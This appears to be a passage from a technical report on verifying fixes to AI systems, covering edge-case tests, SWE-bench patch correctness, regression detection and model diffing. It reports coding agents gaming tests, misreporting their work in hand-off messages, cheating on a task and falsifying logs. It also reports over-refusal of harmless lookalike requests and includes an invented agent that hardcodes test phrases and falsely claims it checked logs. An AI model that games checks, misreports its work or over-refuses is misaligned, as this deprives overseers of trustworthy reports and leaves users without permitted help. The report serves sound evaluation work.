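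The researchers had written both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs, so the two might have been unusually alike. To address this objection, they used the "blind writer", GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that saw the release note, the task's requirements and a typical input, but not the program, the possible repairs or the hidden inputs. Three of its 176 usable inputs matched a hidden one. Without them, the 7.0% rises to 9.0%, still far below 41.0%.

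The researchers also had the writer mark inputs for which the old output was no longer required, then dropped those inputs. The share of wrong repairs let through rose to 15.7%, because the writer had wrongly marked many of the inputs that revealed the change. A person should therefore decide which old behaviour is still required.

The percentages also depend on which wrong repairs are in the candidate set. When the researchers enlarged the set from 405 fragments to 1,491, only 27.8% of wrong repairs passed on typical inputs, because many of the new ones failed in obvious ways. The edge input reduced this to 4.5%.

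A reviewer of the spam filter can use the editor's description of the change in place of a release note. The old filter was wrong about the messages that the fix is meant to catch, so its labels are useful only for messages that the fix shouldn't affect. A person has to label the others.

### Tests that the repairing model writes for itself

Coding agents often write their own tests, so Chen and colleagues also measured how much these tests help. Each of four models wrote inputs from the release note before making its repairs. The table shows how many wrong repairs passed each type of check, out of 456 attempts per model and type.

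| Repairing model | Typical inputs | With the model's own inputs | With the researchers' edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 49 | 30 | 7 |

The models' own inputs reduced wrong repairs every time, but none of these reductions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The edge input's effect was significant for every model except GPT-5.6-luna, which made few wrong repairs even without it.

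One explanation is that a model that misreads the release note repeats the mistake in its tests. If so, another model's tests should catch more of its errors. Chen and colleagues checked this on the 21 tasks where every model had written usable inputs. On average, a model's own inputs missed 16.1% of its wrong repairs, and other models' inputs missed 18.7%. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs generally worked best, whichever model had made the repair. This suggests that a test writer's capability matters more than its independence, although the comparison was unplanned and covered only four models.

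### Errors that one edge input misses

The researchers next added 233 hard distractors to the menu, which were fragments that gave the same output as the old program on typical inputs. This produced 297 wrong programs in the test tasks, and nearly all of them passed on typical inputs. On the edge input, 31 passed, or 10.4%. The average pass rate over tasks was higher, at 16.8%, because the 31 were concentrated in seven tasks. On the blind writer's inputs, 24 passed, but only 10 programs passed on both these and the edge input.

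Many of the survivors had a limit that was slightly wrong or a condition that was too general. One edge input tests only one point in the range of inputs that a change affects, so it can miss errors nearby. Testing values on both sides of a limit catches more of these errors. If the editor of the spam prompt writes "treat prize messages asking for less than €5 as spam", the reviewer can try fees of €4.99 and €5.00, and a fee written as "five euros".

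A menu may not represent the mistakes that models make when they write freely. In a final experiment, the models wrote whole programs, and the researchers examined the incorrect ones that ran without errors on a typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Let through by typical inputs | Let through with the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
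| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna was the strongest model in the experiment, and its errors were much harder to catch. It made so few that the 48.1% is a rough figure, since its 23 wrong programs came from only nine of the documented changes. The researchers did not test a flagship model as a repairer. Even so, a stronger model did not make the check's remaining errors rarer here. With the edge input in place, 5.8% of GPT-5.6-luna's attempts ended in an accepted wrong program, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 4.3% for qwen3.6. (gpt-oss-20b's figure is low partly because 30% of its replies contained no usable program.)

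In this experiment, the models also had to state the correct output for each of their own tests, and they were often wrong. Their tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Models can be useful for proposing inputs even when the outputs they give are unreliable.

### Searching for inputs that separate two patches

Choosing edge cases to test requires somebody to guess where a fix might go wrong. A search can instead look for an input on which two versions of the code behave differently. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) does this for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues whose passing patches METR showed to maintainers. The paper's tool, PatchDiff, compares a model's patch with the one the project's developers wrote.

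1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. It selects up to ten that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
2. For each selected function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code. The model has to work out how the patches differ and write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It makes ten attempts.
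3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it, using the results from the developers' version.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

One issue concerned SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) produced an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate was imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. A model's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then generated a test with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version correctly rejected the point, but the model's version accepted it.

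The study covered 877 accepted patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so the researchers first ran all of each project's tests and found that 68 of the accepted patches (7.8%) were wrong. They then used PatchDiff and found that 260 of the 877 (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patches. Of those 260, 215 had passed the full set of tests.

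But a difference is not necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify the behaviour. For example, one patch let users save a figure, but the figure had no drawing surface after reloading, and nobody had specified whether it should. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the reported problem but broke something else, and 6 solved it for only some inputs.

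If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong (22/77 × 260). Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives 97, or 11% of all accepted patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that this overstated the tools' solve rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points in their abstract and 6.4 in their main text. The estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong, so the true figure could be higher. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, caution that the estimate also depends on how well the 77 patches represent the rest, and they report the raw counts instead.

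The search worked partly because it targeted the difference between the patches. In a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found separating tests for 56, while two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. This comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 patches and CoverUp for only 40.

For the spam filter, the reviewer can give a language model the old and new prompts and ask for messages that the two would label differently. The reviewer then runs both prompts on those messages to see which labels differ. There is no developers' patch to compare with, so the reviewer has to sort the differences into intended, harmful and undecided. The undecided ones often lead to a question for staff, such as whether they want newsletters that advertise competitions.

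### What has happened to SWE-bench since

Better coding agents still write wrong patches that pass the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and ran them on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code around each change. It also wrote wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then more tests to reject those patches.

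The new tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. One of the tasks was to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other types of password to text. They failed when tested with a numeric password, a simple edge case.

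Stronger tests can also reject correct work. When Yu and colleagues read their new tests for all 500 tasks, they found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' own solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

The original tests had this fault as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentioned. Because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of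 it. Every model OpenAI tested could also reproduce solutions or specific details of some tasks from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For 9.4% of all tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (their records of past changes).

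The tests that a reviewer writes for similar inputs can also be too strict or too weak. The reviewer can check for strictness by running the tests on a different but acceptable solution, such as someone else's spam-filter prompt. To check for weakness, the reviewer can run them on a deliberately bad fix, such as a prompt that blocks every message containing the word "won". If that prompt passes, the test set needs more legitimate prize notices.

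### Over-correction on harmless lookalikes

When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it may also start refusing harmless ones that resemble them. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" shares a verb with "How do I kill a person?" A test that contains only harmful requests can't detect these mistaken refusals, so it must also include harmless lookalikes and score them separately.

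Yang and Wang's tests on mechanics problems show a similar trade-off in recent models, although they used impossible problems rather than harmful requests and changed the prompt rather than the training. The ordinary prompt let a model report a problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". The changed prompt replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and required the model to name and explain the defect. With the changed prompt, the models were better at rejecting impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones.

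| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Judged by the number of pairs with both answers right, the change clearly helped three models and slightly hurt Sonnet 5.5. Most of the valid problems lost were ones the models accepted but failed to solve. With the new format, Opus 4.8 rejected two valid problems and Sonnet 5.5 rejected none. A reviewer should therefore check both whether the model answers harmless lookalikes and how good its answers are.

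With the ordinary prompt, another model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems. These rejections don't show that it could spot flaws, because it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems. Each time, its stated reason was that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand.

An earlier score for the old version can be a poor baseline, even on the same test. Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 the same 30 impossible problems with the ordinary prompt on four occasions. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 in the first three runs, but only 12 in a fourth that began about a day after the first collection of results. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its behaviour varied that much. The new format produced 30 rejections, which was 18 more than the ordinary prompt produced in the run made alongside it, but only one more than the earlier 29.

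## Finding what used to work and no longer does

The fifth check compares the old and new versions message by message. In the invented spam example, the edited prompt had a net gain of 30 correct labels on the 1,000 visible messages. It correctly labeled 70 messages that the old prompt had got wrong, but mislabeled 40 that the old prompt had got right. The figures given earlier showed only net changes.

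| | Repaired | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 65 | 5 | +60 |
| Real messages | 5 | 35 | −30 |
| All messages | 70 | 40 | +30 |

The 40 newly wrong messages are the regressions that the score of 850 hides.

### What an average conceals

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and compared the answers to each test question before and after. On 393 multiple-choice questions, the new prompt for GPT-4o-mini repaired 31 answers and broke 23, a net gain of 8. On a legal task with 49 questions, the net change was only one answer for each model, but 13 answers changed with one model and 17 with the other. But when GPT-4.1 Mini had to remove private details from queries, the new prompt repaired 10 answers and broke none. A reviewer who saw only the net gains of 8 and 10 would have thought the multiple-choice and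 privacy fixes about equally safe.

Some regressions appear only when the input changes slightly. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers on altered inputs, using only examples that both versions had labelled correctly before the alteration. After retraining, one model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 46% to 73%. But when stray spaces were added to the input, the old version kept 69% of its answers and the retrained version kept only 45%.

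A list of 40 broken messages is easier to judge if they are sorted into groups such as newsletters, customer orders and bank alerts. *CASPER* (2026) calls such groups slices and ranks them by how likely a change is to have harmed them, so that a team can test the most likely ones first. When the change was a new model, testing in this order found the harmed slices sooner than testing in a random order.

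### Whether the net gain is real

McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, asks whether a net gain could be luck. It ignores the 780 messages that both prompts got right and the 110 that both got wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 110 messages whose result changed would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse. With b messages repaired and c newly broken, the test statistic is

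χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 40)² / 110 = 900 / 110 ≈ 8.2.

If the prompts were equally good, a value this large would occur only about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). When few messages have changed, an exact calculation that treats each change as a coin toss is safer.

The p-value is valid only if nobody used these messages to make the fix, but the editor had read all of them. On the fresh messages from the earlier check, the new prompt repaired 46 and broke 44. That gives χ² ≈ 0.04 and p ≈ 0.83, which is no evidence of a gain.

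Even a real net gain can be unacceptable. Suppose the new prompt catches more spam but blocks three of the six bank alerts in the test set, all of which the old prompt delivered. The finance team wants to know whether the new prompt meets the guardrail the reviewer set earlier, a limit of 2 lost alerts in 1,000. A prompt that just met that limit would block three or more of six alerts about once in six million tries, so the new prompt fails. An exact McNemar test on these alerts alone gives p = 0.25, which many people would report as "no significant difference", but that test compares the two prompts with each other and doesn't check the new one against the limit.

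### Separating regressions from noise

Some of the 40 labels may have changed by chance, so the reviewer again needs to compare repeated runs, this time of the old prompt on all 1,000 messages. If any two runs disagree on about 20 messages, with 10 going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, then roughly 10 of the 40 regressions are probably due to chance.

This comparison gives the number of regressions but doesn't show which messages they are. To find them, the reviewer runs each of the 40 messages ten more times with each prompt. The original runs don't count, because they were used to select the messages. If the old prompt is right ten times out of ten and the new one only once, the message is a regression. If the old prompt is right six times and the new one five, the old prompt never handled that message reliably.

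A single comparison can also miss regressions. If the old prompt always delivered a bank alert and the new one delivers it 70% of the time, the alert will look unchanged in seven comparisons out of ten. The reviewer should therefore repeat the runs for every message this important, including those that seemed unaffected.

Noise varies widely between models, so a reviewer has to measure it in the system being checked. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran three models at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from their answers, and between 0.7% and 2.7% of test items still changed result at least once. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs disagreed on 5.37% of results overall, but the number of disagreements ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

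One run before a fix and one after aren't enough to measure well what the fix broke, because results can also change between identical runs. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested ways of running a model faster, some of which were supposed to leave its answers unchanged. It proposes checking that accuracy stays within one percentage point and that the share of changed results is at most half a point higher than between identical runs. Two settings that stored numbers less precisely passed on accuracy but failed on changed results.

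The researchers also ran the unchanged system three times. Between 0.74% and 1.83% of results differed, depending on which two runs they compared. When they estimated the noise from the two most similar runs, their check wrongly failed the third. They recommend at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order, because requests reach a live system in varying order.

*AgentAssay* (2026) calls a drop in pass rate a regression only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum size set in advance. The minimum size matters when a test has so many cases that even a trivial drop is significant. When there are few cases, as with the six bank alerts, a real regression may not be statistically significant. *Exact on Paper* deals with this by allowing a third verdict, "inconclusive", which a reviewer can treat as a reason to collect more cases.

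### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the editor rewrites the prompt to protect bank alerts, and the reviewer tests it on 300 new ones, and all of them arrive. A prompt that blocks 1% of alerts would still pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident only that the prompt blocks no more than about 1% of alerts. At 500 alerts a month, that could mean five lost alerts a month.

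More generally, after n trials without a failure, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Alerts tested, none blocked | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test alerts resemble the ones staff will receive. Running 30 alerts ten times each doesn't count as 300 trials, because the ten runs of one alert will mostly agree. Results on 300 alerts from one bank are weak evidence about another bank's alerts. Even though the old prompt delivered all 300, the new one could still be losing one in 200 that the old one would have delivered.

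### Agents that break their own earlier work

Regressions matter more when each fix builds on the last. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code left by the previous one. After each request, hidden tests checked the new behaviour and everything that earlier requests had added, but the agents never saw the results. The agents completed about 95% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of chains ended with every test passing. Depending on the model, 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain broke a test that had been passing.

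A judge model then read the records of 4,787 failed requests and assigned a cause to each. Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain and 28% of all failures. In 1,251 of these cases, the agent broke a test of older behaviour. In 1,111 of those, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken something it built itself in a conversation it could no longer see.

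In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to let users combine several decorators, which are wrappers that change how a Python function behaves. It checked the project's history for older behaviour that it should preserve. The decorators had only just been added, so it decided there was none and redesigned them. GPT-5.6 had added them itself in request 8, and two of that request's tests failed after the redesign.

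The judge's labels are approximate. In an earlier round, two judge models chose the same label only 55% of the time, and in a second set of labels for these failures, the regressions come to 48% and 31%. The hidden tests, which don't rely on a judge, give a similar figure. Of the 4,787 failed requests, 1,403 (29%) broke a test that had been passing.

The agents' own tests rarely caught their failures. An agent that has forgotten by request 15 what it promised in request 8 will not write a test for it. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed their request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions.

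Repairs can cause regressions too. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a request had failed and allowed one repair, the share of completed chains rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, but the share with a broken test also rose, by 3 to 9 points. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs. Retries that could see the previous attempt's test results did somewhat better on the tests for the bug itself, though not significantly. They also failed other tests more often, which reduced their apparent advantage. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, so seeing the earlier results may not have caused the extra failures. The pattern is still a good reason to rerun the whole comparison after every repair, including the tests that passed the first time.

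### Keeping tests from one fix to the next

A team that writes new tests for every fix can lose track of what the system was already supposed to do, as the agents in *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did. The paper describes a way to prevent this. Its agents maintain a library of "skills", which are saved instructions and pieces of code that they rewrite as they gain experience. Each skill has its own set of tests.

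1. **Save past runs.** The system keeps up to 64 runs in which the agent used the skill, including failures. Each record contains the task, every tool the agent called, the answer and whether it was correct.
2. **Write tests from them.** A language model turns these runs into eight tests with reworded inputs and marks each one as critical or as a warning. It discards any test that the current version fails.
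3. **Freeze the tests.** When the agent proposes a new version of the skill, the system runs all eight tests on it. They stay the same until the system has accepted or rejected that version.
4. **Commit, repair or roll back.** If every test passes, the new version replaces the old one. If more than half of the eight fail and are critical, the system keeps the old version. Otherwise, it returns the failures to the agent, which has up to three attempts at a repair.
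5. **Refresh the tests.** Every 50 rounds, the system writes new tests from more recent runs of the accepted version.

The tests are of three types. Here is an invented example of each for the spam filter.

| What the test checks | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer | A reworded bank alert gets the label "not spam" |
| The steps taken | The mail program passes the whole message to the model, not just the first 500 characters |
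| A past failure | The filter never answers "This looks like spam", which the mail program can't read |

Checking the steps can reveal a regression before it affects an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a skill removes duplicate passages from search results and then ranks the rest. An edit improves the ranking but also deletes the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same as long as the results contain no duplicates, so a test of the answer alone may pass. A test that requires the removal step fails, and the agent can restore that step while keeping the better ranking.

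The researchers tried the method on three benchmarks with four systems for proposing edits. With the tests, accuracy on old tasks at the end of each experiment was 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher than without them, and accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. The loss of old abilities fell from 13.9 points on average to 5.0. Checking added about 14% to the running time in the default setting.

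Yi and colleagues compared their method with an older kind of regression test that replays saved inputs and requires exactly the same output. Skills checked the older way passed 97.2% of tests on inputs like those used for checking, but only 71.0% on paraphrases kept hidden from the whole process. Skills checked with the new method passed 96.1% on the familiar kind of input and 90.3% on the hidden paraphrases.

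Freezing the tests also helped. With frozen tests, 9% of the versions that the system accepted after a repair harmed performance on old tasks, compared with 24% when a model wrote tests to suit each proposed version. A faulty edit can pass if its own behaviour helps define what counts as correct.

The researchers tried the method on 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless ones. It missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly blocked 8% of the harmless ones. Saved runs can also preserve old mistakes. When the researchers recorded buggy outputs as correct for 60 skills, the tests blocked 31% of the later fixes. Retiring tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%. In ordinary use someone has to supply that answer, so a reviewer should read a failed regression test before rejecting a fix over it.

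### A limit on the average loss

Yi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much one accepted change can harm old tasks. Suppose n old tasks depend on a skill, each scored between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of them for which passing the tests guarantees that performance has not fallen. Covered tasks then lose nothing, and each of the others can lose at most 1. The average loss is therefore at most

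(number of uncovered tasks) / n = 1 − coverage.

The researchers estimated coverage of 0.86 for their default setting, so an accepted change could lower the average score on old tasks by at most 0.14.

The limit depends on strong assumptions: the tests judge covered tasks without error, only one skill changes at a time, and the estimate of coverage is right. In practice, covered tasks got worse after 4.0% of accepted changes, compared with 18% for uncovered ones. Covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the total loss because most tasks were covered. If the tests wrongly certify a covered task with probability ε, the expected loss is at most 1 − coverage + ε × coverage. Measured error rates of 2.5% for tests that a program could check and 7% for those that needed a judge model raise the limit from 0.14 to between 0.16 and 0.20.

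When several skills change at once, each can pass its own tests while the combination fails. Extra tests of parts shared by two skills caught 71% of the regressions that the separate tests had missed, but only 52% when five skills changed together.

The 0.14 limit applies to an average, so a filter could also lose all six bank alerts in the test set and stay far below it. The tests were more useful as evidence for people judging whether edits were safe. The accuracy of eighteen software-engineering students rose from 54.8% to 84.6% when they could see the tests alongside the change.

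### Looking for changes that nobody listed

Every test so far checks behaviour that a person or a past run had already identified as worth protecting. To find other changes, the reviewer can run the old and new versions on a large sample of real inputs and ask a language model to describe how the results differ. Unlike the earlier search for inputs that separate two patches, this doesn't start from a guess about where the fix might go wrong.

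Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model compare two versions' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and list the differences. They grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group in a sentence, such as "uses more tables". They then tested each sentence on 500 new prompts, recording how often it applied and how often it pointed to the right version. This method revealed several undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For one of them, a programmatic count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

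Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more weight on avoiding false alarms. They group the prompts by subject. For each group, a model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how they differ. A second model is given the description and a new answer, without being told which version produced the answer, and scores how well it fits each version. They report a description only if these scores separate the versions better than chance, after a correction intended to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the descriptions reported.

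*Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible next word. It can therefore find tendencies that rarely show in the answers, but it needs access to those probabilities. The table shows how the three methods did on known changes.

| Method | Known change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | One of 36 personalities, added through the prompt | Found in every run, from 65% of the prompt groups on average |
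| Kempf and colleagues | Training on risky financial advice | Found |
| Kempf and colleagues | Training to assume that the user is a woman | Missed |
| *Diff Mining* | Hidden biases | About a third found in one pass |

The perfect score in the first row comes from an easy test, because a personality set by the prompt affects most answers. The assumption about women hardly ever appeared in answers to the 1,000 prompts, so no method that uses only those answers could have found it.

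False alarms are harder to measure because nobody can be sure that two versions behave identically. The closest test used a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On questions about personality and values, none of Pope and colleagues' 135 descriptions passed. On 50 groups of prompts that mostly asked the model to complete a text about a person or thing, an average of 10 descriptions passed, because the altered model more often left its answers blank or got facts wrong. A report of no differences therefore applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

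For the spam filter, the reviewer can run both prompts on 10,000 messages from the logs. Based on the fresh test, about 900 should get a different label. Nobody has labelled these messages, but a model can sort the 900 into groups and describe each group, for example "genuine delivery notices that the new prompt blocks". The reviewer then tests each description on other messages and asks staff which changes they mind. As a control, the same model should describe the differences between two runs of the old prompt. If it finds equally convincing patterns there, its descriptions are not reliable.

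This method works best for changes that affect many messages. Something that happens once in 10,000 messages has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and if it appears only once, the model has no pattern to describe. The reviewer can make rare changes easier to catch by adding more important messages, such as orders and contracts, while keeping them separate from the random sample so that the estimated rates stay correct.

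## Inspecting the change and how it was made

The sixth check is to read the change. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a coding agent makes the next fix to the spam filter. The agent can edit the prompt and the code around it, and the score rises to 900. Any of the following could have helped the fix look good.

| What the agent did | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|
| Added code that returns "spam" for any message containing one of 50 phrases from the test messages | The new code |
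| Changed the labels of 30 test messages | The list of changed files |
| Made the test script strip out confusing formatting, which the mail program still passes to the model | The steps between an incoming message and its label |
| Wrote "checked on a month of logs" in its hand-off message, without opening the logs | The record of its commands |

Testing with new messages would expose the 50 phrases but not the third problem, because the new messages would go through the same test script and get the same help.

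### An order of reading

1. **What changed.** The reviewer compares the complete old and new versions, not just the files that the agent mentions, and starts with those it had no reason to touch, such as the tests, the labels and the scoring script. A program can then search the new prompt and code for any run of eight words that also appears in a test message, though it will miss paraphrases.
2. **Whether the tested part is the part that staff will use.** The reviewer follows one real message from the mail server to its label, then follows one test message, and notes where the two routes differ.
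3. **How the agent made the change.** The record of commands and the hand-off message come last, because someone who has just read a confident summary is likely to see in the code what the summary describes.

### A perfect score for an unused library

The second step is easy to skip when the score is high. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table, an on-screen grid whose columns people can sort and resize. The original is part of Microsoft's Fluent UI and uses the web framework React. The agents had to recreate it in another framework, Angular, as a library of components that other programmers could use in their own software. The written task explicitly ruled out a single large demo. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

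The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, including one that checks whether clicking a column heading twice sorts the column in descending order. The tests interact with a web page, so they can test a library only through a demo that displays it.

Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed, and their instructions described the tests as an aid and not the goal. The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance.

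| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs with an unused or missing library part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with small tests of their own, which did not operate the table as a user would. One agent considered trying the table in a browser but decided against it. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other run, by GPT-5.5, never used the tests and produced a library much like those from the runs without access to them.

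To find out what the scores measured, Ma and colleagues audited each library for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for the library code that implemented each feature, then for places where the demo called it. The 12 runs with tests available gave 48 cases. In 28, the demo used the library's code. In another 12, the library had the code, but the demo never called it and used its own copy of the logic. In the remaining 8, only the demo implemented the feature.

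The researchers then checked the audit with a no-op ablation. They replaced the working code of one library part with a no-op, which is code that does nothing. They kept the part's name and inputs so that the program still ran, then repeated the tests for that part. Two runs that had both scored 222 gave different results for resizing. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo's own copy of the code handled the resizing. In the Claude run, 12 of the 29 failed.

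Disabling any of the 12 unused parts changed no test result. Disabling one navigation part that the demos did use made 15 of 34 tests fail, and disabling another made 7 of 34 fail. Without these controls, a test that still passes might only mean that the edit failed to disable anything.

The agents' hand-off messages described libraries that did not match what they had delivered. One GPT-5.5 run reported that it had built sorting, selection and resizing, along with "standalone table primitives", but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Quality was also lower in runs where the demo did use the library. Every Claude run without the tests included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 tests of its own, while none of the six Claude runs with the tests available included either.

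Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, a term they reserve for cases where the agent exploits a faulty or leaky measure. They argue that their measure was sound: a correct library passes all 222 tests, the agents could not read the test code, and nobody told them that passing was the goal. But the task was to build a reusable library, and a demo with no library behind it could also pass. Because the score left out this main requirement, the result fits this report's broader definition of specification gaming. The researchers leave open whether the agents knew they were neglecting the library.

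The sample is small, with one task and two agents. The researchers are right that one well-controlled case is enough to show that a failure happens, but it gives little evidence of how often. Even if the 12 runs were a random sample, 7 failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 85%. The contrast with the first condition is also weaker than it looks in the table. In that condition, the agents delivered no demo for the tests to use. The researchers wrote demos that called the libraries, so the audit had no duplicate logic to find. One of those libraries had no code for moving around the table with the arrow keys, although the audit counted its navigation as sound.

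The reviewer can run the same ablation on a copy of the spam filter in a few minutes. They replace the prompt that the mail program loads with "Answer 'not spam' to every message" and rerun the 1,000 test messages. If the tests use that prompt, the filter will miss all the spam and the score will fall sharply. If the score doesn't change, the test script is using its own copy of the prompt, and nobody has tested the prompt that staff will get.

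### Reading the record

The record of an agent's work usually contains the commands it ran, the files it opened and the results it saw, and often some of the model's written reasoning about what to do. A reviewer can check each claim in the hand-off message against this record. If the agent says it tested the filter on a month of logs, the record should contain a command that opened them.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for inspecting its work. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models that had tried to cheat, the models did not always admit it, and they called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In *ALEval*, by contrast, most models readily admitted to reward hacking, so a model's answer seems to depend heavily on the task and the question.

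An agent may also falsify a record that it can write to. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could cheat by opening the file that contained the number. It cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When told in the prompt that a grader would read the log of its guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and made up log entries in 26 of those 45. It cheated significantly less when told instead that every command would be reviewed. The reviewer therefore needs a record that the system running the agent keeps where the agent can't edit it. Telling the agent about the review in advance also helps.

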